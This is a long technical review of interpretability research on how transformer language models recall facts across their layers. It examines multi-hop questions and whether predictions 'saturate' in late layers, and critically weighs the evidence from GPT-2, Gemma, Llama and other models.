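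This result makes it less likely that the country's token already holds "Paris" before the handoff. If it did, swapping France for Japan just before the handoff should usually leave "Paris" in place. The edit changed the vector by only 1% to 5% of its length and still changed the city, so the model seems to use the country's identity until late. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a Jacobian-lens direction for "Japan" may overlap with the directions of facts that usually accompany Japan.

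The conversion from country to capital needn't happen at the last position. The fixed matrix that determines what an attention head copies can itself map a country to its capital, and the matrix of head L9H8 in GPT-2 Small appears to do this in part. Geva and colleagues checked the cases where attention delivered the answer. In 30.2% of those cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose matrix ranked the answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In those cases, the head could take in "Japan" and output "Tokyo".

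The model could turn the country into its capital at the country's own token, in an attention head that writes to the last position, or in an FFN at the last position after the country has arrived there. Only the third possibility requires argument formation. The country swaps in Gemma are evidence against the first but don't distinguish between the other two.

### When enrichment fails

Merullo and colleagues suggest that both accounts could be right for different prompts, with heads copying the bare name only when the early layers haven't already added the fact to the subject's vector. They leave open how and when the two mechanisms interact.

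One could check this without any new intervention by comparing prompts within a single relation. Argument formation should appear more often when the answer has a low rank at the subject's token than when it has a high rank. Noun plurals would be a good relation to test because their results in GPT-2 Medium are mixed.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found signs of both routes in single models. They trained Gemma, Llama 3, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on invented facts, such as which actors appeared together in a made-up film. They then ran each original model on a test sentence but used the trained model's weights at selected token positions. Replacing weights keeps the state that earlier layers built and changes only what the model does with it next, whereas activation patching replaces the state and erases what those layers put into it.

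Using the trained weights at the first actor's name and at the last position nearly restored the trained model's performance. Using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the top five predictions. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough.

The cases where the last position was enough match the three-stage account most closely. The original weights processed the first actor's name, so that token couldn't contain the new fact, but the model still retrieved it at the last position. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of this ability came from the FFNs in the last quarter of the layers and from the attention heads' output matrices.

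The match is incomplete because Nief and colleagues didn't check whether the actor's name ever ranked first at the last position. The heads' output matrices are also part of the mechanism, so some of the conversion may happen before an FFN acts. Much of the evidence for the three stages comes from smaller GPT-2 models, but GPT-2 XL had a much weaker route through the last position than Gemma and Llama 3, and seemingly the strongest route through enrichment. A model may also store facts learned from a few templated texts in different places from facts that appeared throughout its original training.

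### A test that would separate the accounts

The missing experiment would change only the country represented at the last position. In GPT-2 Medium, the natural place to do this is after layer 18 on the Poland prompt, when "Poland" still ranks first. The experiment would replace the part of the state that represents Poland with a China component of the same size, then run the remaining layers. It would also stop the last position from attending to earlier tokens in those layers, so that it couldn't retrieve Poland again.

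| Output after the change | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Beijing | The later layers use the country at the last position |
| Warsaw | The answer comes from something else in the state |
| China | The change set the output word but didn't supply an argument |

It is hard to find a direction that represents "China" without also representing "Beijing". Adding the unembedding vector for "China" may just make the model output "China", since from layer 7 onwards, adding such vectors at Gemma's last position sets its output. The difference between two capital prompts may already contain both cities.

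One could get a better direction by averaging the difference between the last-position states for China and Poland over questions about their languages, currencies and continents, but not their capitals. The answers vary from question to question, so they should partly cancel, while anything the states share about the country should remain. If no common direction remained, that would suggest that the country isn't present at the last position in a reusable form.

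Deleting "Poland" from the state would be easier, but it would also remove the main competitor of "Warsaw". "Warsaw" could then become the top prediction sooner even if the later layers need the country. Comparing its logit with those of other capitals would avoid this problem. If the later layers do need the country, the logit of "Warsaw" should fall relative to those of "Prague" and "Beijing" after the deletion.

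*MicroLens* includes a swap at the last position for questions that chain two facts, but not for single facts. The same tool could run the swap for single facts too, and the official-language task would be a useful comparison with the capitals task. Argentina hardly rises at the last position in the official-language task, so replacing it there with another country should change the answer less often than in the capitals task.

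## What do questions that chain two facts show about the stages?

Attention heads copy words from the prompt for many reasons, so finding "Poland" at the last position is weak evidence that the model is preparing an argument. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the argument of capital-of is "Texas". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so if "Texas" appears inside the model, the model must have recalled it rather than copied it.

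The model might recall Texas and still not use it. "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together in text, so a model could learn to associate them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this a shortcut and leave out test questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training. To test whether the model uses Texas in a question like the one about Dallas, one has to change which state is represented inside the model and see whether the capital changes too.

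### Reading the state and the capital in Gemma-3-4B-it

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu gave Gemma-3-4B-it 46 questions of this form about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, the latter asking for the country's capital. The model answered 25 of the US questions and 30 of the others correctly. Most of its errors give the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, as if the model had found the argument but not applied the second relation to it.

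The Jacobian lens scores words by their average effect on present and later outputs. On the correctly answered questions, it ranks the state among its top five words at the city's token from a median of layer 7 of 34. For world cities, the country enters the top five at layer 15. The logit lens shows the state only from layer 22 and the country only from layer 24. On the Dallas question, the top word at the city's token stays "Dallas" until layer 28, so looking only at the top word would miss the state for about 20 layers.

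At the last position, the state enters the Jacobian lens's top five before the capital on 23 of the 25 US questions. The median layer of entry is 23 for the state and 27 for the capital. This is the order one would expect if the state were the argument and the capital the answer.

Entering the top five isn't enough to count as argument formation. On the Dallas question, "Texas" is the lens's top word at the last position only at layer 25. "Dallas" then leads from layer 26 to 30, and "Austin" leads from layer 31, so the top word doesn't switch directly from the argument to the answer. This reading isn't strictly comparable with the one for Poland, because the Jacobian lens tracks the next word less closely than the logit lens does.

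The order differs for the world questions, where the capital enters the top five no later than the country on 23 of 30 (77%). Zahedi, Zhu and Wu note that a memorised shortcut from city to capital would produce this pattern. But the country is readable at the city's token well before the capital enters the top five, and an attention head could read it there and deliver the capital directly, as head L9H8 in GPT-2 Small partly does. The model would then use the country to reach the capital without the country ever coming first at the last position.

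### Swapping the state

To test whether the model uses the state, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu made the same swap as for single facts, but at strength 4 instead of 2, for example replacing Texas with California. The swap succeeds if the model answers "Sacramento". They tested 40 pairs of US questions:

| Edit | US questions | World questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the state or country at the city's token, Jacobian-lens direction | 92% | 98% |
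| Same swap, logit-lens direction | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at its own token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last position | At most 8% | At most 22% |

Changing the state at the city's token succeeded more often than changing the city, which suggests that later layers read the state there. Random edits never succeeded. If the model relied mostly on a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should have left the answer "Austin" unchanged.

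The 98% for world questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model answers them by a shortcut. One explanation is that the model uses both routes and the edit overrides the shortcut, since it adds the new country at four times the old one's strength. Removing the country without adding another would be a better test. If the model still gave the same capital, the shortcut would be enough on its own.

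*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar edit in a model that takes images as well as text. Each question shows a national flag and asks, for example, which administrative division contains the country's capital. On 40 such questions, the experimenters replaced either the country alone or both the country and the capital. Replacing the country alone can redirect the final answer, so at least some later steps must depend on it.

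### Does the failed swap show that the last position ignores the state?

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu conclude that the model uses the state to compute the capital at the city's token, and doesn't use the state at the last position. This would count against the three-stage account.

A second experiment supports them. They copied whole vectors from a question about Oakland into the question about Dallas. Copying the vector at the city's token changes the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the vector at the last position changes it only from layer 25 on. The model therefore moves the information it needs to the last position at about layer 25. The corresponding layer for single facts was 22. The difference would fit an extra step taking extra layers, although the single-fact prompts also differed in having worked examples.

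But, as with single facts, copying a whole vector can't show whether the last position holds "California" plus a request for a capital or already holds "Sacramento". The failed swap is meant to distinguish these cases, but it can't do so alone, because an edit can also fail if it uses the wrong direction or acts at the wrong layer.

On the Dallas question, swapping Texas for California at the last position made the model answer "California", so the edit set the output word instead of supplying an argument. This is likely in late layers even if the model does use the state there. In Gemma, a word's Jacobian-lens direction grows more similar to its unembedding vector towards the top, so adding a large amount of the "California" direction increasingly just makes the model output that word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related change in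 Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the lens shows concepts in the middle layers but the predicted next word in the last few.

The edit also has only two or three layers where it could work. Before layer 25, the last position's vector doesn't yet determine the answer, and heads can still bring in Texas after the edit. By layer 27, the capital is typically already in the top five. In the layers between, the swap would need to be strong enough to change the argument without making it the output. Repeating the swap at several strengths in those layers would be a fairer test.

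The swaps at the city's token are good evidence that the state matters there. The evidence that it doesn't matter at the last position is weaker, and it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, one prompt format and one way of choosing the direction. The 22% success rate on world questions is also well above the zero from random edits, so the country at the last position may matter in some cases.

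### Two routes at once in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to approximate the model's FFNs with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt.

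In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step route coexists with a shortcut. A single prompt can therefore involve both kinds of recall, and the question is how much each contributes.

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Pushing the "Dallas" features below zero weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other states' capitals. Pushing down the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. So the model seems to process the state and the relation separately before combining them. The "say a capital" features resemble the fixed part of the layer-10 FFN in GPT-2 Small, which favours capitals in general.

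Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from the Oakland question made the model answer "Sacramento". Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this on one prompt, and they say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also swap a group of features, so the result is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the state than evidence of the token position where it does so.

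### Hundreds of questions in six open models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied a larger and more varied set, with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 questions and removed any that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they then sampled 172 to 656 questions that it had answered correctly.

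They decoded vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into another prompt in place of a placeholder word and has the model describe what the placeholder refers to. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one description named the entity, and the first layer at which this happened, on average.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate entity, at the first entity's token | Intermediate entity, at the last position | Answer, at the last position |
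| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
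| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, "John Lennon" is readable at the token for "Imagine" long before "Yoko Ono" is readable at the last position. Biran and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recall the facts in steps, resolving the first in the early layers and the second in the later ones.

The evidence from the last position alone is less clear. In both Pythia models and Llama 2 7B, the intermediate entity appears there before the answer on average, but in the other three models the answer appears first. Each average counts only the questions where the decoding succeeded, so the averages cover different questions and don't give the order on any single one. Still, they make it unlikely that those three models usually show a clear argument stage at the last position, even when they seem to recall the intermediate entity elsewhere.

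The late steps look more like the original account. Biran and colleagues decoded the output of each attention and FFN step at the last position and checked whether its top word was the model's prediction. On correctly answered questions, the top word matched more often for FFN outputs than for attention outputs in all six models, for example 48% against 22% in Llama 3 70B. Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 XL, so the second step of a chain may depend more on FFNs than recalling a single fact does.

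### Arriving too late

Biran and colleagues also looked at questions where a model knows both facts separately but fails to chain them. They propose that the model sometimes retrieves the first fact too late, when the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second.

To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model on from there. This gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. Some choice of layers produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token position.

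That is an upper limit on what the method could fix in practice, because a question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. Still, if some failures happen because the argument forms late, the depth at which it forms affects accuracy as well as the shape of the plots. Lv and colleagues made a similar suggestion about single facts.

Chaining facts without written reasoning remained difficult for much larger models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

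### Longer chains

If models worked through a chain one fact at a time, longer chains should make the order easier to see. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four facts. They used the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues.

On two-fact questions, the intermediate entity becomes readable at the first entity's token before the answer becomes readable at the last position. The order reverses on four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, where the answer is readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate entity is readable at the first entity's token only from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, guided by the whole context, and that later attention heads select the answer from them.

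Decoding from such early layers is noisy, because a vector with little information can lead the model to write about a famous entity that happens to be the answer. Liu and colleagues filtered the descriptions for this reason, and report that the reversal on four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B remains after filtering. But an answer that is readable at layer 4 isn't necessarily the source of the final output. When Liu and colleagues disrupted the last tokens' vectors in the early layers, the effect was strong in GPT-J and much weaker in Llama 3 8B.

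Even on two-fact questions, the answer appears at the last position of Llama 3 8B at layer 10.1 on average, slightly before the intermediate entity, which appears there at layer 11.8. Biran and colleagues found the same order in that model with different questions.

The order is clearer in a model trained specifically to chain facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the prompt gives an entity, then the first relation, then the second. By layer 5, the logit lens assigns the intermediate entity a high probability at the first relation's token. The second relation comes later in the prompt, so the model has to resolve the first fact without it. In the Dallas prompt, by contrast, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so the model could in principle combine both relations into one step when it reaches the city.

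### When models go straight to the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the reciprocal-rank method from the 2023 study to 18 two-step tasks, mainly in Llama 3 (3B). The prompts contained ten worked examples and usually didn't name the relations. In the task that translates a word's opposite into Spanish, "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico".

In plots for correct answers, a word's antonym rises in the ranking before the antonym's Spanish translation does. When the task is to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never becomes readable before the year. Both tasks have the form g(f(x)), so this form alone doesn't determine whether the model computes f(x) as an intermediate step.

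Most examples fall clearly into one group or the other. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate result reached at any layer, and 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. An average curve of medium height would therefore mostly reflect a mixture of the two groups.

They then looked for a property of the tasks that predicts the difference. For each task, they fitted a fixed displacement from the embedding of the input to the unembedding vector of the final answer, and measured how well it pointed to the answer on new examples. The intermediate result appeared less in tasks where the displacement fitted better (r² = 0.65 across tasks in Llama 3 3B, and 0.61 to 0.75 in four other models). On this view, the model can treat two relations as one function if adding a single vector, as in word2vec, accounts for both.

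The fit measure may exaggerate this. Khandelwal and Pavlick used cosine similarity, and birth years probably have similar unembedding vectors, so a displacement that points towards years in general could score well without picking out the right year. Counting how often the displacement lands nearest the correct answer would show whether it picks out the right one. Intermediate results may also be harder to decode in some tasks, since the method tracks only the first token of a director's name. A second decoding method gave similar curves but a weaker correlation (r² = 0.30).

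Passing through the intermediate result doesn't seem to make the model much more accurate. Across tasks, it was only weakly correlated with accuracy (r² = 0.22). When all tasks are pooled, the intermediate result appears more clearly on correct answers than on wrong ones, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mostly to the two groups containing different mixes of tasks. Within individual tasks, it also appears on many questions that the model gets wrong. The published X-shaped plots for single facts don't include this comparison with wrong answers.

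Researchers tested whether the model uses the intermediate result by moving one vector between prompts that share the first step but differ in the second. For example, they moved a vector from a prompt asking for the opposite of "excessive" in German to one asking for the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish. If the vector carries the opposite as an argument for the translation step, the Spanish word for "insufficient" should become more likely.

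The Spanish translation of the transplanted word gained 0.20 on average, the German translation gained 0.24, and the original Spanish answer lost 0.95. The Spanish gain suggests that the later layers applied the new prompt's second step to the transplanted word. The German gain means that the vector also carried the other prompt's second step, or its finished answer. Effects were smaller on examples where no intermediate result had been readable, which is some evidence that the intermediate results in the plots reflect what the model does.

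## Does the answer stay settled once it has appeared?

After "Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, four more layers run before the model outputs a word. Saturation in those layers could mean that the top token stays the same, that all token probabilities stay the same, or that the vector at the last position stops changing. An unchanged vector implies unchanged probabilities, which imply an unchanged top token, but the reverse implications don't hold. Merullo and colleagues make the weakest claim in a figure caption and the strongest in their main text, where they say the model stops updating the vector once it has the answer.

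### Stopping the computation early

The term "saturation" comes from Geva and colleagues, whose 2022 paper needed only its weakest sense, in which the top token at some layer is already the model's final prediction. If that happens at layer 10, a program that stops there outputs the same word and skips the remaining layers. However, it is difficult to know at layer 10 that the top token won't change again.

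Their solution uses the fact that an FFN's output is a weighted sum of the rows of its second matrix, with weights that depend on the text. Geva and colleagues sorted these rows into clusters of similar vectors. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they recorded which clusters supplied the ten largest contributions at each layer, and whether the top token settled there. On a new passage, the program stops at the first layer where the active clusters resemble those of passages that settled there more than those of passages that hadn't.

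They tested the rule on WikiLM, a language model with 16 layers. Stopping early gave the full model's prediction 94.1% of the time and saved 3.2 layers on average, or 20% of the computation. Classifiers trained on the whole vector did about as well, with 94.4% agreement and 18.8% saved.

Geva and colleagues chose WikiLM because GPT-2 settles on its final top token later. GPT-2 needed every layer to reach that token in 34.15% of the passages, compared with 15.22% for WikiLM. About a third of these ordinary predictions in GPT-2 therefore have no saturation stage.

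The same paper has evidence that the late layers do change the scores. Geva and colleagues measured how the ten largest FFN contributions at each layer affect the top token's score in a GPT-2 model with 24 layers, the same number as GPT-2 Medium. In the last two layers, some of these contributions lower the score sharply. The extreme values at both ends come from 1.7% of the vectors. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and raise the scores of rare words. Geva and colleagues suggest that these pass the distribution on without changing the top tokens. The whole distribution could stay the same only if the vectors lowered the scores of all the leading words by about the same amount, which the paper doesn't report.

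### How the answer can stay first while its probability drops

In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues found that the probabilities of both the country and the capital fall in the last layers. This happens with zero, one or two worked examples, though the fall is fairly slight when there are examples. They argue that Merullo and colleagues missed it by plotting ranks rather than probabilities.

Some invented logits for a vocabulary of four words show how a plot of ranks can hide the fall:

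| Token | Before the last layer | After its attention heads | After its FFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 4.0 (70%) | 4.0 (40%) | 3.6 (33%) |
| France | 3.0 (26%) | 3.0 (15%) | 2.5 (11%) |
| not | 1.0 (3%) | 3.5 (24%) | 3.5 (30%) |
| a | 0.0 (1%) | 3.4 (22%) | 3.4 (27%) |

"Paris" ranks first in every column, so its reciprocal rank stays at 1, but its probability falls by more than half. In the attention step, the logits of "Paris" and "France" do not fall, and both become less probable only because the logits of "not" and "a" rise. In the FFN step, the logits of "Paris" and "France" fall.

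The sharpest fall in the real model occurs on prompts without examples, which are a poor test of the claim by Merullo and colleagues because they described saturation on one-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. Without examples, the capital ends with a probability of only 5.53%, and Lv and colleagues say that the model tends to continue with safe words such as "not", so the capital may not rank first on many of these prompts. The smaller fall with one or two examples is closer to the setting Merullo and colleagues described, and it is enough to contradict their claim that the model stops updating, at least in GPT-2 Small.

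### Heads that add frequent words

Lv and colleagues trace the fall in GPT-2 Small to both components of the last layer, layer 11. Most of that layer's attention heads put their weight on the first token, whatever the prompt. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as a sign that a head is inactive.

The heads still add something to the last position. Lv and colleagues decoded what the heads copy from the first token. For some heads, it decoded to frequent tokens such as "the", "a", "and" and the full stop, and for others, to single letters or fragments unrelated to the question. Blocking the heads one at a time didn't remove the effect, which suggests that many of them contribute a little.

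To test this, they forced the heads to attend only to the last position. The capital's probability after the attention step rose from 13.41% to 31.68% on prompts without examples.

This intervention removes what the heads copied from the first token, but it also makes them process the last position's own vector, which already favours the capital. Part of the gain could come from this new input. Setting the heads' outputs to zero, or to their average over unrelated text, would show how much of the gain comes from removing the frequent words.

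### An FFN that pushes towards an average token

Lv and colleagues analyzed the layer 11 FFN with the same regression they used at layers 9 and 10, which expresses the output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector, the intercept b. Several layer 11 heads have large positive weights, up to 1.55, while the incoming stream has a weight of 0.01. The FFN therefore amplifies much of what the heads have just added.

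They compared the intercept with the unembedding vector of an "average" token:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_U] = \sum_v w_v\, u_v$$

Here u_v is the unembedding vector of token v, and w_v is the frequency of v in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that the paper uses as GPT-2's training corpus. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine between b and this average is 0.933, which is too high in 768 dimensions to plausibly be chance.

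The main text makes the stronger claim that b points from the correct answer towards the average token. The appendix supports this for two other models. After projection onto the plane of the two vectors, the cosine is 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 Large. A random direction in the plane would have a cosine at least this high about 7% and 27% of the time, respectively. The appendix calls the corresponding figure for GPT-2 Small "relatively small", so in that model b clearly points towards the average token, but not clearly away from the correct answer.

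Direction alone also doesn't show that the intercept b lowers the capital's probability, because changing every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting b from the stream is the better test, and it raised the capital's probability.

Lv and colleagues give the figures in separate passages. They fit together if the 15.51% in their appendix is the result of changing the attention heads alone:

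| Zero-shot prompts, GPT-2 Small | Capital after the last attention step | Capital after the last FFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Heads attend only to the last position | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| The same, with b subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

On this reading, changing the attention nearly triples the final probability, and subtracting b adds another ten percentage points. Even without its constant part, the last FFN lowers the capital's probability from 31.68% to 25.93%, so an input-dependent part of the FFN must also contribute to the drop.

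### Is the fall universal, and is it caution?

Lv and colleagues call this a universal mechanism against overconfidence that doesn't depend on the model, the task or the number of examples. In their appendices, though, they say they tested the link to the average token only in GPT-2 models, because they lacked word frequencies from the other models' training data, and they describe this hypothesis as anecdotal.

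Subtracting the intercept of the last FFN raises the answer's probability in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B, as it does in GPT-2. This shows that the constant part of the FFN works against the answer in those models, but not that it points to an average token. The attention half of the mechanism does not carry over to Llama-2 7B. In both the base and chat versions, the last layer's heads help the correct answer on balance, and only one of them attends mainly to the first token.

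Their explanation for the fall is that a model pays a high price in training for being confidently wrong. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the capital follows a phrase with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, and one groups all other words together, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when p = q. Suppose that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" 30% of the time in the training text, because writers often continue with "a", "not" or "located". A model that gives "Paris" 90% has an average loss of 1.64, and a model that gives it 30% has a loss of 0.61.

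So the lower probability could be accurate rather than too low. The sentence can continue in other ways, and the last layer may be correcting a distribution that gave one candidate too much probability. This would also explain why the fall is smaller with worked examples, which make a city name the likely next word. Counting how often each capital follows the phrase in OpenWebText would help to decide between the two explanations. If the final probability is close to that frequency, the last layer is calibrating the prediction, but if it is well below, "anti-overconfidence" is the better name.

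### The order of the other candidates

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the layers after a saturation event do. They extended the definition of saturation from the top-ranked token to every rank, so that the k-th saturation layer is the layer after which the token in k-th place no longer changes. In their example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

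Researchers applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text, keeping only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the second-ranked token settled after the first, the third after the second, and so on to the fifth. Agreement with this strict order at individual positions was only moderate, but higher than in any of 1,000 random shufflings. An image classifier showed the same tendency, and a speech recognition model showed it for the first three ranks.

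Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model chooses the top token, then switches to choosing the next, and so on. From the vector at a given layer, a classifier could identify which rank the model was choosing a token for with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

But they found a similar result in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. The order held up to fourth place, and the classifier reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. They conclude that the architecture itself produces the order.

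There may be a simpler reason why the top places settle first. The highest scores in a long list usually have the widest gaps between them. If the upper scores follow an exponential distribution, the average gap between places k and k + 1 is proportional to 1/k, so the gap between first and second place is on average three times the gap between third and fourth. If later layers then made small random changes to all the scores, the top places would settle before the lower ones, without any switch from one task to the next.

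Their intervention doesn't rule this out. They took pairs of positions in one text where GPT-2 XL predicts the same next word, such as "artist", but settles on it at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other. They copied the whole vector from layer 25 of the early case into the run of the late case. The top token then often settled immediately. Vectors copied from layers before the early case had settled almost never had this effect.

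They interpret this as a switch that the vector carries. However, the copied vector already ranked "artist" first and kept it there through the remaining layers of its own run, so one would expect the same layers to do so again, given the same earlier text. In a vector from before that point, the top token had yet to change. The result is therefore close to what one would predict without any switch.

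The late layers affect which words rank second and third, and this ranking appears to be informative. When GPT-2 XL's top word was wrong, its second choice was right 31.99% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17.14% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Second choices may settle early mostly in easy text, which could explain some of this gap.

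The layer table for Poland lists only the top token, so it can't show whether the late layers do anything comparable after "Warsaw" appears. It would be easy to check whether "Poland" stays in second place or falls below other cities.

### Answers of several tokens

Most of the evidence on the three stages concerns one-token answers or the first token of longer ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tracks every token of one-, two- and three-token answers in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A model runs once for each token it generates, so each token of a longer answer has its own path through the layers.

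The experiment used questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, and kept only the ones that the model got right. At each layer, the tuned lens gave the rank of the token that the model would eventually output. These are the approximate layers at which that token first reached the top:

| Answer token | Pythia-6.9B (32 layers) | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
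| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. After "New York", the text nearly determines the word "City", so that word needs little recall. About five layers remain for saturation after the first token appears and about 20 after the third, so the length of this stage can vary widely within a single answer.

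A token can reach the top rank and then lose it at a later layer, so the researchers also recorded the last layer at which a token's rank crossed each threshold, after which it stayed within it. They report the same qualitative pattern as for first appearance, which suggests that later tokens of an answer also settle at earlier layers. The layer numbers are probably early, because the tuned lens tends to show the answer sooner than the logit lens does.

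The extra depth for longer answers is also less general than the table suggests. When the models gave wrong answers that were still names or facts, the first tokens of longer answers took no more layers than one-token answers.

The answer can stay unsettled for much longer on tasks with a fixed set of options. On multiple-choice exam questions, Pythia-6.9B had the four option letters among its leading tokens by about the middle of the network, but the letter with the best average rank kept changing in the second half. When the model labeled the sentiment of a text, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer, so when the answer was "negative", it must often have taken the lead very late. Predictions therefore don't usually switch early and then stay settled, even in models where they do so for capitals.

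### What remains of saturation

The claim that the vector stops changing is the hardest to defend. Lioubashevski and colleagues tested an exit rule for GPT-2 XL that stops the computation when the vectors of two consecutive layers point in nearly the same direction. At its most accurate setting, the rule skipped only about 0.3% of the layers (a 1.003× speedup). A rule based on their classifier, which predicts whether the top token has settled, skipped about 16%.

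This comparison is only suggestive, because the first rule has an adjustable threshold and a looser setting would skip more layers. The accuracies are also puzzling. The rule that ran almost every layer should match the full model, yet it predicted the next word correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the classifier rule. But in GPT-2 Small, the capital's probability falls inside the last layer, which is direct evidence that the vector changes.

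That fall also shows that the decoded distribution does not generally stay fixed across the late layers. It might still stay fixed in particular models or on particular prompts, which one could test by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each late layer's decoded distribution and the final one. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Csordás and two co-authors found in 2025 that deeper models use their additional layers for fine-grained adjustments. Continued small changes after the top token has settled would fit that finding.

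The answer stays settled only in the sense that the top token stays fixed, and this is largely true by definition. Every prediction settles by the last layer at the latest, so the answer always stays first once it has settled. The number of layers remaining after that point is more informative. Four layers remain after the switch to "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium, none for about a third of GPT-2's predictions on Wikipedia text, and perhaps 20 for the last token of a three-token answer in Pythia.

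The difference between the senses matters when a model samples its next word instead of always taking the top one. If the toy model above stopped before its last layer, it would still put "Paris" first, but sampling would produce "Paris" 70% of the time instead of 33%.
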